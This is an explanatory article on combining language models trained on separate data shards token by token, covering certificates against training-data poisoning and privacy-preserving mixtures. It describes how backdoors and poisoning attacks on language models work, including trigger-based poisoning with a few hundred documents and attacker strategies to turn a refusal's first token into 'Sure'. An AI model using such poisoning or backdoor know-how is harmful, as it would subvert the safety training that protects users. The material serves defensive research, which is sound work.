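# Combining language models trained on separate data, one token at a time: what the guarantees cover over a long output

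## How an ensemble trained on separate data writes text

Anyone who can slip text into a language model's training data has some influence over what the model writes. One way to limit this influence is to split the data into disjoint parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. These models form an ensemble that writes a single text. At each step, every member predicts the next piece of text, a fixed rule combines the predictions into one choice, and all the members continue from that choice. Each training example is in only one shard, so it helps train only one member, which makes it hard for a few bad examples to outweigh the rest.

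Researchers have built such ensembles for several purposes. Ghitu and Wicker use one to prove that an attacker who tampers with a limited number of training examples cannot change the opening of a response (*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, 2026). Privacy systems such as SubMix train their models on separate parts of a private corpus so that no single record changes the output much (described in Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, 2026). To protect copyright, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues combine two models trained on different protected works, so that the pair is unlikely to output a passage that only one of them has memorised (*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, 2024).

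### How one model writes

Language models write in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. They come from a fixed vocabulary, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. Multiplying them along a text gives the probability of the whole:

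$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. Each factor depends on every earlier token, and this dependence causes most of the problems with guarantees for long outputs.

A decoding method picks the next token from the probability distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, greedy decoding always writes "Yes", while sampling at the model's own probabilities writes "No" about three times in ten. Greedy text tends to be repetitive, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Beyond Tokens*, and a greedy choice can also miss a better sentence that begins with a less likely word. With either method, the chosen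 token is added to the text and the model runs again on the longer input.

Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining on a very large corpus produces a general model, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining hundreds of models separately would be very expensive, so the members of an ensemble are normally fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, the base model. In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of requests that call for a software tool, divided them into 500 shards of only 100 each, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. The ensemble picked the right tool for 67% of test requests, compared with 40% for the base model.

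### What the attacker may change

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. In the work on ensembles, the attacker adds or removes training examples. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary testing easily misses a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

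In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

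The poisoning budget, $k$, is the number of examples the attacker may insert or delete. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it means deleting the old version and inserting a new one. An attacker with a budget of four can therefore add four examples or rewrite two. Ghitu and Wicker also allow the attacker to know the data, the architecture and the training settings, so the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

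Two kinds of attack fall outside this budget. The first goes through the base model. All members start from it, so a backdoor planted there reaches every one of them, and the certificates for fine-tuned ensembles assume that the base model is clean. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of several small models and found that the backdoor survived a clean fine-tuning pipeline.

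The other is a supplier whose data is all bad. If a vendor contributes 2,000 of 50,000 examples and has corrupted them all, an even split over 20 shards puts about 100 of them in each, so every member trains on corrupted examples. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to example-level budgets in *Defense via Consensus*. They instead train one model per source, which requires knowing where every example came from.

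### Splitting the data so that one change stays in one shard

The method for splitting the training data goes back to image classification. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, wanted a classifier whose answer on a given image provably stays the same after a certain number of changes to the training set. This requires care in assigning examples to shards. If examples are assigned in rotation by their order in a list, inserting one near the front moves every later example into a different shard, so a single change alters every member of the ensemble.

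Levine and Feizi avoid this with a hash, a fixed function that turns an example into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by the number of shards determines which shard the example goes to. For images, their hash was the sum of the pixel values. The hash depends only on the example itself, not on the other examples, their order or the size of the data set, so inserting or deleting an example changes exactly one shard. An altered example generally has a different hash, so a replacement can remove an example from one shard and add one to another, which is why it counts as two changes.

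Training must also be deterministic. Otherwise, training twice on the same shard could produce different members, and a member might change when only the data in other shards had changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, so that each member depends only on its shard. Sampled decoding raises the same issue for text, and fixing the random numbers in advance, independently of the data, solves it.

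### The certificate for a single vote

Nobody can compute what one poisoned example does to a large neural network that trains on it, so the certificate assumes the worst case, in which a single changed example in a shard lets the attacker choose everything that shard's member says, on every prompt and at every step. In practice this is surely too pessimistic. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, spread evenly over 20 shards, would come to about a dozen per member, which may well be too few to teach a member anything. But the assumption removes any need to reason about training and leaves only counting.

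Let $V_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $V_2$ the number for the runner-up. The difference is the vote margin. With $k$ changes the attacker controls at most $k$ members, and the best use of each is to take a vote away from the winner and hand it to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two. The winner is therefore safe if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

because at least one vote of the margin then remains.

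A customer asks an ensemble of 20 members whether a shop accepts returns of opened laptops. For the first token of the reply, 14 members vote for "Yes", 4 for "No" and 2 for "It", so "Yes" leads by a margin of 10 votes.

| Members the attacker controls | "Yes" | "No" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | "Yes" |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | "Yes" |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | tie |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | "No" |

The rule certifies four changes, since $2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$ is within the margin and $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$ is not. Whether five changes could alter the answer depends on how the ensemble breaks ties. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the answer with the lower index, so their exact theorem would certify five changes if "Yes" has the lower index and four if "No" does. A token's stability radius is the smallest number of changes that could alter it. A certificate gives a lower bound on this radius, so certifying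 four changes means the radius is at least five. Making a particular token win, such as a harmful one, can take more changes than dislodging the winner, and Ghitu and Wicker certify that number separately.

The certificate can be used without a clean data set. Suppose the 20 members trained on data containing four planted examples. Deleting those four examples would give the clean data set, and the certificate covers every data set within four changes of the one used for training. An ensemble trained on the clean data would therefore also have begun its reply with "Yes".

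The same reasoning applies to backdoors, as Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. If the customer's question contains the trigger, the vote in the table is on the question with the trigger included. The certificate holds for that exact input, so a certificate for a prompt without the trigger does not cover the same prompt with it. The certificate also does not help if the trigger would have misled the clean ensemble.

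The number of members limits how many changes an ensemble can certify against. An attacker who controls half of the members can at least force a tie, so 20 members can never certify against more than 10 changes, even if they all agree. More shards raise this limit but leave each member less training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi split 50,000 training images into 50 shards. Single members classified 56% of test images correctly and the ensemble 70%, and half of all test images were both correct and certified against nine changes. With 250 shards, the limit rose from 25 changes to 125, but accuracy fell to 35% for single members and 56% for the ensemble. Because the members disagreed more, the number of changes against which half of the test images were both correct and certified fell from nine to five.

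### From one vote to a text

A classifier gives one answer and stops. To write a text, the ensemble has to vote again and again, and it does so in a loop:

1. Every member reads the prompt and the released prefix, meaning the tokens the ensemble has written so far.
2. Every member computes its own next-token distribution.
3. A combining rule turns these predictions into one token. In the simplest rule each member votes for a token and the token with the most votes wins. Other rules first merge the members' probabilities and then draw from the result.
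4. The ensemble releases that token and adds it to the prefix, and all members return to the first step.

Narang and colleagues use this loop with a random draw in the third step, and Ghitu and Wicker use it with a majority vote. In both cases, all members share one draft, so the four that voted for "No" must now predict the next token of a reply that begins with "Yes".

If each member wrote a complete reply and the members then voted on the replies, the votes would scatter over nearly identical texts, because 20 models seldom produce the same paragraph word for word. Voting token by token keeps every member continuing the same text, but it is slow, since the next token cannot begin until every member has voted on the current one. With 500 members running one after another on a single graphics processor, Ghitu and Wicker measured about 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for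 the base model alone. Running the members in parallel removes most of the delay but needs far more hardware.

### Why the classification certificate no longer suffices

After "Yes" in the laptop reply, 18 members vote for a comma and 2 for a full stop. The margin is 16, so by the rule above the comma still wins after up to seven changes, and the second token looks safer than the first.

According to the table, an attacker with a budget of six can turn "Yes" into "No". All 20 members then predict what follows "No", including the 14 that the attacker never touched, which continue a refusal as they learned to do from clean data. Those 14 might still vote for a comma, or for something else. The certificate of seven changes can't settle which, because it is based on the votes for what follows "Yes", and under this attack that vote never takes place.

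When an ensemble generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next one. Ghitu and Wicker give this as a reason why Deep Partition Aggregation cannot simply run once per token. Its certificate for a token assumes that all earlier tokens are fixed, and this assumption fails if an attacker can change any of them. This problem does not arise in image classification, because changing the predicted label of one photograph does not change the next photograph.

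An attacker limited to four changes cannot replace "Yes", so every member reads "Yes" in the second round and the certificate for the comma applies. The guarantee for a later token can therefore be no stronger than the weakest guarantee before it, and Ghitu and Wicker extend certificates over several tokens on this basis. In this reply, the comma has a margin of 16 but is certified against at most four changes.

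## Voting on a single token

The simplest combining rule is a plurality vote, in which the token with the most votes wins even if it has fewer than half of them. A fixed order of the vocabulary settles ties. The vote counts are enough to calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to make any other token win, and how many to make a particular token win.

Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned assistant for instructions it should refuse to give. Of its 20 members, 12 vote to begin the reply with "Sorry", 5 with "I" and 3 with "Unfortunately". None votes for "Sure". As before, each changed example gives the attacker control of a whole member. With four members, the attacker can switch four votes from "Sorry" to "I", which then wins by 9 to 8. Three members are not enough, so the vote certifies a stability radius of at least four.

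A reply that begins with "I" may still be a refusal, though. The operator of this assistant is more worried about "Sure", so the relevant number is the targeted radius of "Sure". Ghitu and Wicker use the same pair of openings, "Sorry" and "Sure", because many attacks on safety training succeed by changing the first token.

### Installing a chosen token

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for token $c$, let $t$ be the target, and let the attacker corrupt $r$ members. The attacker does best if all of them vote for $t$, because a vote for any other token only strengthens a rival. The target then has at most $n_t+r$ votes. It wins if no rival has more than that, and any rival that would win a tie has at most $n_t+r-1$.

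Any rival above its limit has to lose the surplus, and each corrupted member takes one vote from one rival. The target can therefore win only if the surpluses add up to at most $r$:

$$\sum_{c\neq t}\max\bigl(0,\;n_c-n_t-r+b_c\bigr)\le r$$

Here $b_c$ is 1 if $c$ beats $t$ in a tie and 0 otherwise. The condition is also sufficient, since the attacker can remove the surplus votes first, then take any others it needs from rivals that still have votes. The smallest $r$ that satisfies the condition is the certified bound on the targeted radius, and no attacker with a smaller budget can make $t$ win.

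If "Sure" loses every tie, the count goes as follows.

| Members corrupted | Votes for "Sure" | Most a rival may keep | Surplus votes to remove | Can "Sure" win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 + 2 = 11 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 + 1 = 9 | no |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | no |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | yes |

The attacker needs seven corruptions to make "Sure" win. If the attacker switches seven votes from "Sorry" to "Sure", the result is 7 for "Sure", 5 each for "Sorry" and "I", and 3 for "Unfortunately". If "Sure" won ties, six would be enough.

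The difference between four and seven comes from the five votes that "I" already has. Making the runner-up win takes the fewest changes, so the stability radius is the smallest targeted radius.

A targeted certificate covers only the tokens that the operator listed. A radius of seven for "Sure" does not apply to "Certainly" or "Here", which have their own radii, and the guarantee for a whole list of harmful tokens is limited to the smallest radius among them. If the list includes every alternative to the chosen token, the guarantee is reduced to plain stability. Ghitu and Wicker's experiment with 500 members comes close to this, because they counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

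### Targeted Partition Aggregation

In February 2026 Ghitu and Wicker published an algorithm for this calculation, Targeted Partition Aggregation. It follows the attacker's strategy that changes the fewest votes, in stages they call a cascading reduction. The attacker moves votes to the target token, first from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on.

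Suppose 26 members split their votes 12, 8 and 6 among three tokens, with none for the attacker's target. Moving four votes from the leader to the target gives 8, 8, 6 and 4. The attacker must then take votes from both leaders, because taking them from only one leaves the other in front. Three more moves leave the original three tokens with 7, 6 and 6 votes and the target with 7. The attacker therefore has to corrupt seven members if ties go to the target, and eight if they go against it.

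The same answer follows from a formula. Let $d_i$ be the lead of the $i$-th strongest rival over the target before the attack. To overtake the $s$ strongest rivals, the attacker has to bring them and the target to roughly a common level, which takes at least $(d_1+\dots+d_s)/(s+1)$ moves. When ties go to the target, the smallest sufficient number of corruptions is

$$r_t=\max_s\left\lceil\frac{d_1+\dots+d_s}{s+1}\right\rceil$$

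If a token loses ties, each lead over it counts as one vote larger. In the example, the three fractions are 12/2, 20/3 and 26/4. The largest rounds up to seven, which is also the result from the direct condition.

The algorithm as printed returns six. In its second stage, two tokens fall from 8 votes to 6, which frees four votes, but the printed formula counts only two, the difference between the two levels. It omits a factor for the number of tokens falling together. With that factor, the algorithm returns seven. For a target with no votes of its own, the omission can only make the bound too low, so six is still a sound certificate in the example, though not a tight one.

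The printed formula has a worse problem when the target already has votes. It includes them in its running total and never subtracts them, so it returns the number of votes the target ends up with, not the smaller number the attacker has to change. In the refusal example, suppose the target is "Unfortunately", which starts with 3 votes. Five corruptions are enough to make it win by 8 to 7, but the formula gives eight, so an operator who relied on it would think the reply safe against seven changes. Subtracting the target's initial votes fixes this.

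If the code contains the same error, it could affect the published results. Ghitu and Wicker report a median radius of 249 in the tool-calling experiment, where 500 members allow at most about 250. Near-unanimous votes would correctly give a radius that large. But if the members split 300 to 200 between two tools, the printed formula also gives 250 for the second tool, even though changing 51 votes would be enough to make that tool win.

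A smaller inconsistency concerns ties. The main text guarantees safety for budgets below the computed radius, while the appendix includes the radius itself. Only the main text can be right, because the formula gives a radius of six for "Sure" in the refusal example, and six corruptions are enough to get "Sure" chosen if ties are broken in its favor.

### An earlier version for reinforcement learning

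Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) proved the condition derived above, including its tie-breaking term, in *COPA*, before Ghitu and Wicker presented their algorithm as the first to certify against targeted attacks. *COPA* is about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from logged runs of a task. Its ensemble is made up of policies, each trained on its own shard of the logs, that vote on the agent's next action. For a given poisoning budget, Theorem 4 gives the possible action set, which contains every action that an attacker could make the agent choose. An action's targeted radius is the smallest budget at which it enters this set, so the two results are the same once "action" is replaced with "token".

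Wu and colleagues also show why comparing the target action with the leader alone isn't enough. If three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes and an attacker can change five votes, moving five from the first action to the third leaves them with 5 and 6. The third action now beats the first, but the second still has 9 votes. The full condition excludes the third action, which would need seven changed votes to win. They needed the exact set of actions that could win because they used it to search through every course a poisoned agent might take, and each action wrongly included would have added false branches.

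The counting works because each member has exactly one vote. Wu and colleagues also studied a rule that pools each member's votes over several recent moments. Under this rule, a corrupted member can take different numbers of votes from different rivals, so the attacker has to find a combination of members that lowers all the rivals' totals at once. They proved that computing the exact possible action set is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though checking whether the winner can change at all remains easy.

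*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller, Wicker and colleagues, 2024) certifies ordinary models against both untargeted and targeted poisoning, without using an ensemble or changing the learning algorithm. The 2026 paper was therefore not the first to certify against targeted attacks. Its contribution is to bring this kind of certificate to text generation, where distinguishing a harmful change from any other change matters much more than it does with ten image classes, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

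Wu and colleagues prove that their set is tight, meaning that for every action in it, some poisoned data set within the budget makes that action win. But they choose the learning algorithm for the proof, and theirs copies the most highly rewarded action from the nearest remembered situation, so a single planted run with an enormous reward is enough to control a policy. Nobody fine-tunes a language model that way, so controlling a member could take many more than one example.

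Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*, study ensembles of classifiers whose training labels an attacker can flip. For each member, they calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that would move its vote to a given class. They argue that treating the members as black boxes makes certificates overly conservative. Their results also cast doubt on the idea that splitting the data more finely always makes an ensemble more robust, perhaps because a member trained on a smaller shard can be corrupted with fewer flipped labels. An exact calculation would be far harder for a fine-tuned language model, so the certificates for text still assume that one example is enough to corrupt a member.

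### A second round between the top two tokens

A plurality vote counts only each member's top choice and ignores its scores for the other tokens. In the refusal example, the three members that voted for "Unfortunately" don't affect whether "Sorry" or "I" gets more votes, although each has computed a score for both. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores by adding a second round. The first round is an ordinary plurality vote. In the second, every member votes for whichever of the two leading candidates it scores higher.

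Suppose that every member that did not vote for "Sorry" ranks it second. The second round is then "Sorry" against "I", and "Sorry" wins by 15 to 5 where it had led by only 12 to 5. The attacker now has three ways to replace it:

- Swing the second round. Five corruptions produce a 10–10 tie, so this takes five or six, depending on who wins ties.
- Push "Sorry" into third place in the first round. This takes six corruptions, with two of the votes going to "I" and four to "Unfortunately", so that each has 7 and "Sorry" has 6.
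- Get a different opponent into the second round and have it beat "Sorry" there. "Unfortunately" would lose that contest by 17 to 3, so this takes at least seven.

The certificate has to account for the route that requires the fewest changes. In this example it covers four changes, or five if "Sorry" wins ties, compared with three under plurality.

The general calculation has the same structure. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of changes needed for one class to overtake another, and the number needed for two classes to overtake a third at the same time, then combine these bounds over all possible opponents. The second bound is harder to calculate because the attacker has to divide the stolen votes between two classes. They use a short recursive table to find the best division.

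However, a run-off doesn't always help. In the same example, suppose the second choice of the five members that voted for "I" were "Unfortunately" rather than "Sorry". An attacker could then move three votes from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately", making the first round 9 for "Sorry", 6 for "Unfortunately" and 5 for "I". This eliminates "I", the opponent that "Sorry" could beat most easily, and its five votes pass to "Unfortunately", which wins 11–9. The attack takes three corruptions, one fewer than plurality would have required.

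In practice, the gains outweigh such cases. On three image-recognition tasks, Rezaei and colleagues found that adding a run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation raised the share of test images both correct and certified by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, though accuracy on clean data may fall slightly. The improvement is much larger for the first token of a reply. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned three small language models, with 20 ensemble members for each, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which pairs helpful answers with harmless ones. The table gives the share of test prompts certified against five changes. The last column is for one specific token, which begins a helpful but potentially unsafe answer.

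| Model | First token unchanged, plurality | First token unchanged, run-off | Unsafe opening excluded, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |

One likely reason for the larger gain is that a reply can begin in many acceptable ways, so in a plurality vote more members choose tokens outside the top two. The measures also differ, since the image results count only correct answers, while the text results count any answer that stays the same.

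The last column needs more caution. The printed formula would overstate its radius wherever some members already vote for the unsafe opening. Ghitu and Wicker also used a lower temperature for that column than for the other two, which tends to make the members agree more, so the easier question does not explain the whole gap between the columns.

### Keeping the votes fixed

All these certificates hold only if a member whose training data is unchanged votes exactly as before, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seed in training. They use the shard's number as the seed because different seeds make the members' outputs less alike and improve the ensemble's accuracy. The seed still doesn't depend on the data, so the certificate is unaffected.

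If each member votes for its most probable token, the votes are now fixed as well. Sampling makes them random again. A temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.25, a member that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, "I" 0.3 and "Sure" 0.1 votes for "Sorry" about 94% of the time and for "I" about 6%. At 0.15 it votes for "Sorry" 99% of the time. A low temperature has much less effect when the top two probabilities are close. At 0.25, a member that gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 still votes for the less likely one more than a third of the time.

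If the members draw new random numbers for every request, a vote of 12, 5 and 3 may come out differently on the next run even without tampering. The budget limits how many members the attacker can corrupt, but any number of uncorrupted members may change their votes by chance, so the margin on one run doesn't guarantee the result of the next.

The fix is to choose the random numbers in advance, without looking at the training data. The tokens divide the line from 0 to 1 in a fixed order, each covering a length equal to its probability, and a member votes for the token that covers its random number. In the example at temperature 0.25, "Sorry" covers the line up to about 0.94 and "I" covers almost all the rest, so a member with the number 0.97 votes for "I". If its shard stays the same, its probabilities do too, so with the same number it must vote for "I" again.

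The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the random numbers, because it already allows corrupted members to vote for anything. But each member needs its own number at each position. If all the members drew from one shared stream, a corrupted member that used an extra number would shift the draws of every member after it, so a single changed example could alter many votes.

Ghitu and Wicker sampled at a temperature of 0.25 in their stability experiments and 0.15 in their targeted ones. Their definitions treat the output as fully determined by the training data and the prompt, so each certified figure applies to one particular set of random draws and assumes that every untouched member would have made the same draw after the poisoning. A service that samples afresh for every user does not meet this assumption, even at a low temperature. To meet it, the service would have to fix the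 draws in advance or have its members vote greedily.

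## Averaging the members' probabilities

In a plurality vote, a member that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.51 counts exactly as much as one that gives it 0.99. The main alternative keeps this information by averaging the members' next-token distributions and drawing the next token at random from the result. This average, the mixture, gives token $w$ the probability

$$P(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(w)$$

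where $N$ is the number of members and $p_i(w)$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to $w$. If 12 of 20 members give "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the other 8 give it 0.3, the mixture gives it 0.66. Drawing from the mixture has the same effect as picking one member at random and drawing the token from that member's distribution.

### How far corrupted members can move the average

If an attacker controls $k$ of the $N$ members, the random pick falls on one of them with probability $k/N$. Otherwise the token comes from a member the attacker does not control. The attack can therefore raise or lower the probability of any token by at most $k/N$.

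The same limit holds for any set of tokens. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=\max_{S}\,\bigl|P(S)-P'(S)\bigr|=\frac12\sum_{w}\bigl|P(w)-P'(w)\bigr|$$

Let $P$ be the mixture before the attack and $P'$ the mixture after it. The untouched members contribute equally to both and cancel out, which leaves

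$$P(S)-P'(S)=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}}\bigl(p_i(S)-p'_i(S)\bigr)$$

There are at most $k$ terms in the sum, each between −1 and 1, so the distance is at most $k/N$.

Suppose all 20 members of the refusing assistant give "Sure" a probability of 0.01. One corrupted member can raise the mixture's probability to about 0.06, and four can raise it to about 0.21. If 1,000 users send the same request, one corrupted member can increase the number of replies that begin with "Sure" from about 10 to about 60. In the earlier vote of 12, 5 and 3, one corrupted member cannot change the result, because "Sure" cannot win until the attacker controls seven members.

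One advantage of the bound over a targeted radius is that it does not grow with the number of harmful openings an operator lists. The combined probability of a hundred openings still rises by no more than $k/N$.

But the bound applies to probabilities, and the token itself can still change. Fixing the random number in advance helps only partly. The tokens again divide the line from 0 to 1, and each boundary sits at the total probability of the tokens before it, so no boundary can move by more than $k/N$. The token is safe if the random number lies more than $k/N$ from both ends of its stretch. With 4 of 20 members corrupted, a token in the middle of the line with a probability of 0.9 is safe for only half of all draws. An operator could instead always take the mixture's most probable token, which is safe if it leads the next one by more than $2k/N$, the equivalent of the vote margin in probability.

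### Differential privacy

Most work on mixtures comes from privacy research. Differential privacy guarantees that anything the system releases would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been missing. Someone reading the output can therefore learn little about whether the record was there, let alone what it contained.

Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one record. A randomised system $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

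$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. One record can make an output at most about 11% more likely at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$, and almost 3,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon=8$. The second parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

A plain average does poorly by this standard. Suppose only one of 80 members was trained on text containing a rare surname. The average can give that surname a probability of up to 1/80, while the ensemble without that member gives it practically none. No bound on the ratio of the two probabilities covers this difference, so $\delta$ would have to be 1/80 for a single token, whereas privacy researchers want a $\delta$ of around 0.00001 for the whole output.

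The usual remedy is private training. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model at each training step and adds random noise. The finished model can then answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. Private prediction leaves training unchanged and protects only the tokens users see, but each token uses up some of the privacy budget.

The prediction protocols measure this cost with the Rényi divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows quickly when $P$ gives some token far more probability than $Q$ does:

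$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_w Q(w)\left(\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The order $\alpha$, a number above 1, sets how heavily the largest ratios count.

### SubMix: trusting members that agree

*SUBMIX* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits the private data into parts, halves each part, and fine-tunes one member on each half. All of one person's text stays in the same half. If the two members of a pair predict the same next token, they have probably learned a general pattern, but if they differ, one may be repeating something it memorised.

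For each pair of members, SubMix blends each member's prediction with that of a public model, which was not trained on the private data. It finds the largest share of private prediction that keeps the divergence between the two blends within a set limit, then averages these shares over all pairs to get a single weight $\lambda^*$. It samples the next token from a mixture that gives weight $\lambda^*$ to the members' average prediction and $1-\lambda^*$ to the public model's.

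For each token, the protocol also calculates how much the mixture would change without each part, and subtracts that amount from the part's privacy budget. Once any part's budget runs out, the public model alone generates all later tokens.

The 2022 experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (the WikiText-103 data set) and on patents, mostly with 8 parts and so 16 members. The measure of quality was perplexity. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. On the Wikipedia text, the public model scored 37.5 and ordinary fine-tuning 20.0. SubMix scored 26.9 over 1,024 predictions at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 2, while DP-SGD did no better than the public model. SubMix thus achieved about 61% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper's introduction puts it at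 nearly 75%.

The stated $\varepsilon$ of 2 is also easy to misread, because it is a Rényi divergence of order 2 under a looser notion that Ginart and colleagues call operational privacy. Even if the guarantee were ordinary Rényi privacy, the conversion they give would turn it into a differential privacy $\varepsilon$ of about 13.5 at $\delta=0.00001$.

The shared weight makes the system more vulnerable to poisoning. With 8 parts, one corrupted member makes up 1/16 of the members' average. By disagreeing with its partner, it can also lower $\lambda^*$ by up to 1/8, which changes how much every other member counts. Together, the two effects can move the distribution by up to 3/16, three times the bound for a plain average of 16 members. The corrupted member can also use up its part's budget, which switches the whole system to the public model. If the public model is clean, this wouldn't produce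 harmful text, but the owner would lose everything the fine-tuning added.

### PMixED: pulling each member towards a public model

PMixED gives each member its own weight. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, pull every member towards the public model until the two are close enough, and only then take the average. Member $i$ gets the weight

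$$\lambda_i=\max\bigl\{\lambda\in[0,1]:\;D_\alpha^{\leftrightarrow}\bigl(\lambda p_i+(1-\lambda)p_0\,\|\,p_0\bigr)\le\beta\alpha\bigr\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the public model's distribution, and the double arrow means the limit must hold in both directions. The limit $\beta\alpha$ is calculated from the privacy budget, the number of members and the number of tokens to generate. The divergence always increases with $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the weight.

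Suppose the public model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02, the order is 2 and the limit is 0.4. A clean member that gives "Sure" 0.01 and otherwise predicts like the public model is already well within the limit, so its weight is 1 and its prediction stays as it is. For a corrupted member that gives "Sure" a probability of 1, the condition becomes $\log(1+49\lambda^2)\le 0.4$, and its weight is 0.10. After the pull, its probability for "Sure" is

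$$0.10\times 1+0.90\times 0.02\approx 0.118$$

In the experiments, PMixED also chose a random subset of members for every token. With 80 members and a 3% chance for each, an average of 2.4 members were chosen, and about 9% of tokens came from the public model alone. A corrupted member has a large weight in a token's average when it is chosen, but its mean weight over the random choice is still slightly below 1/80.

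The models were again GPT-2, with $\varepsilon=8$, $\delta=0.00001$ and 1,024 predictions. On WikiText-103, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning. PMixED beat DP-SGD by about 1 point on WikiText-103 and by 3 on One Billion Word, a collection of mostly unrelated sentences. With $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 4, PMixED was hardly better than the public model.

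PMixED's guarantee is stronger in this comparison because it covers the removal of a whole shard (about 11,500 text sequences on WikiText-103), while DP-SGD's covers one sequence. But DP-SGD's guarantee holds no matter how many tokens are generated. PMixED also requires sampling from the full mixture, and Flemings and colleagues warn that greedy decoding, or sampling only from the most likely tokens, could leak more information.

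### Charging only for the privacy used

PMixED counts the same privacy loss for every token, even one on which all members and the public model agree. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), by the same three researchers, avoids this overcounting with a method called AdaPMixED. After computing a mixture, AdaPMixED leaves out each member in turn, measures how far the distribution moves, and counts the largest of these distances as the token's privacy loss.

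It also screens each request beforehand with a rough, noisy comparison of the members and the public model. If they differ sharply, pulling the members toward the public model would remove most of their contribution anyway, so the public model generates that token alone and only the check adds to the privacy loss.

The exact accounting made far more difference than the screening. Over 9,728 predictions on WikiText-103, PMixed used an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 and reached a perplexity of 38.07. Exact accounting alone lowered these to 0.96 and 31.42. Adding the screening lowered $\varepsilon$ further to 0.92 but raised perplexity to 31.75. With 100 members, AdaPMixED made almost 100,000 predictions on this data set at $\varepsilon=5.25$, with a perplexity nearly 2.5 points lower than that of DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$. On medical papers and flight-booking dialogues, it matched or beat DP-SGD.

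The drawback is that the privacy loss now depends on the private data. The operator doesn't know the loss in advance, and publishing it would leak information unless the operator first adds noise.

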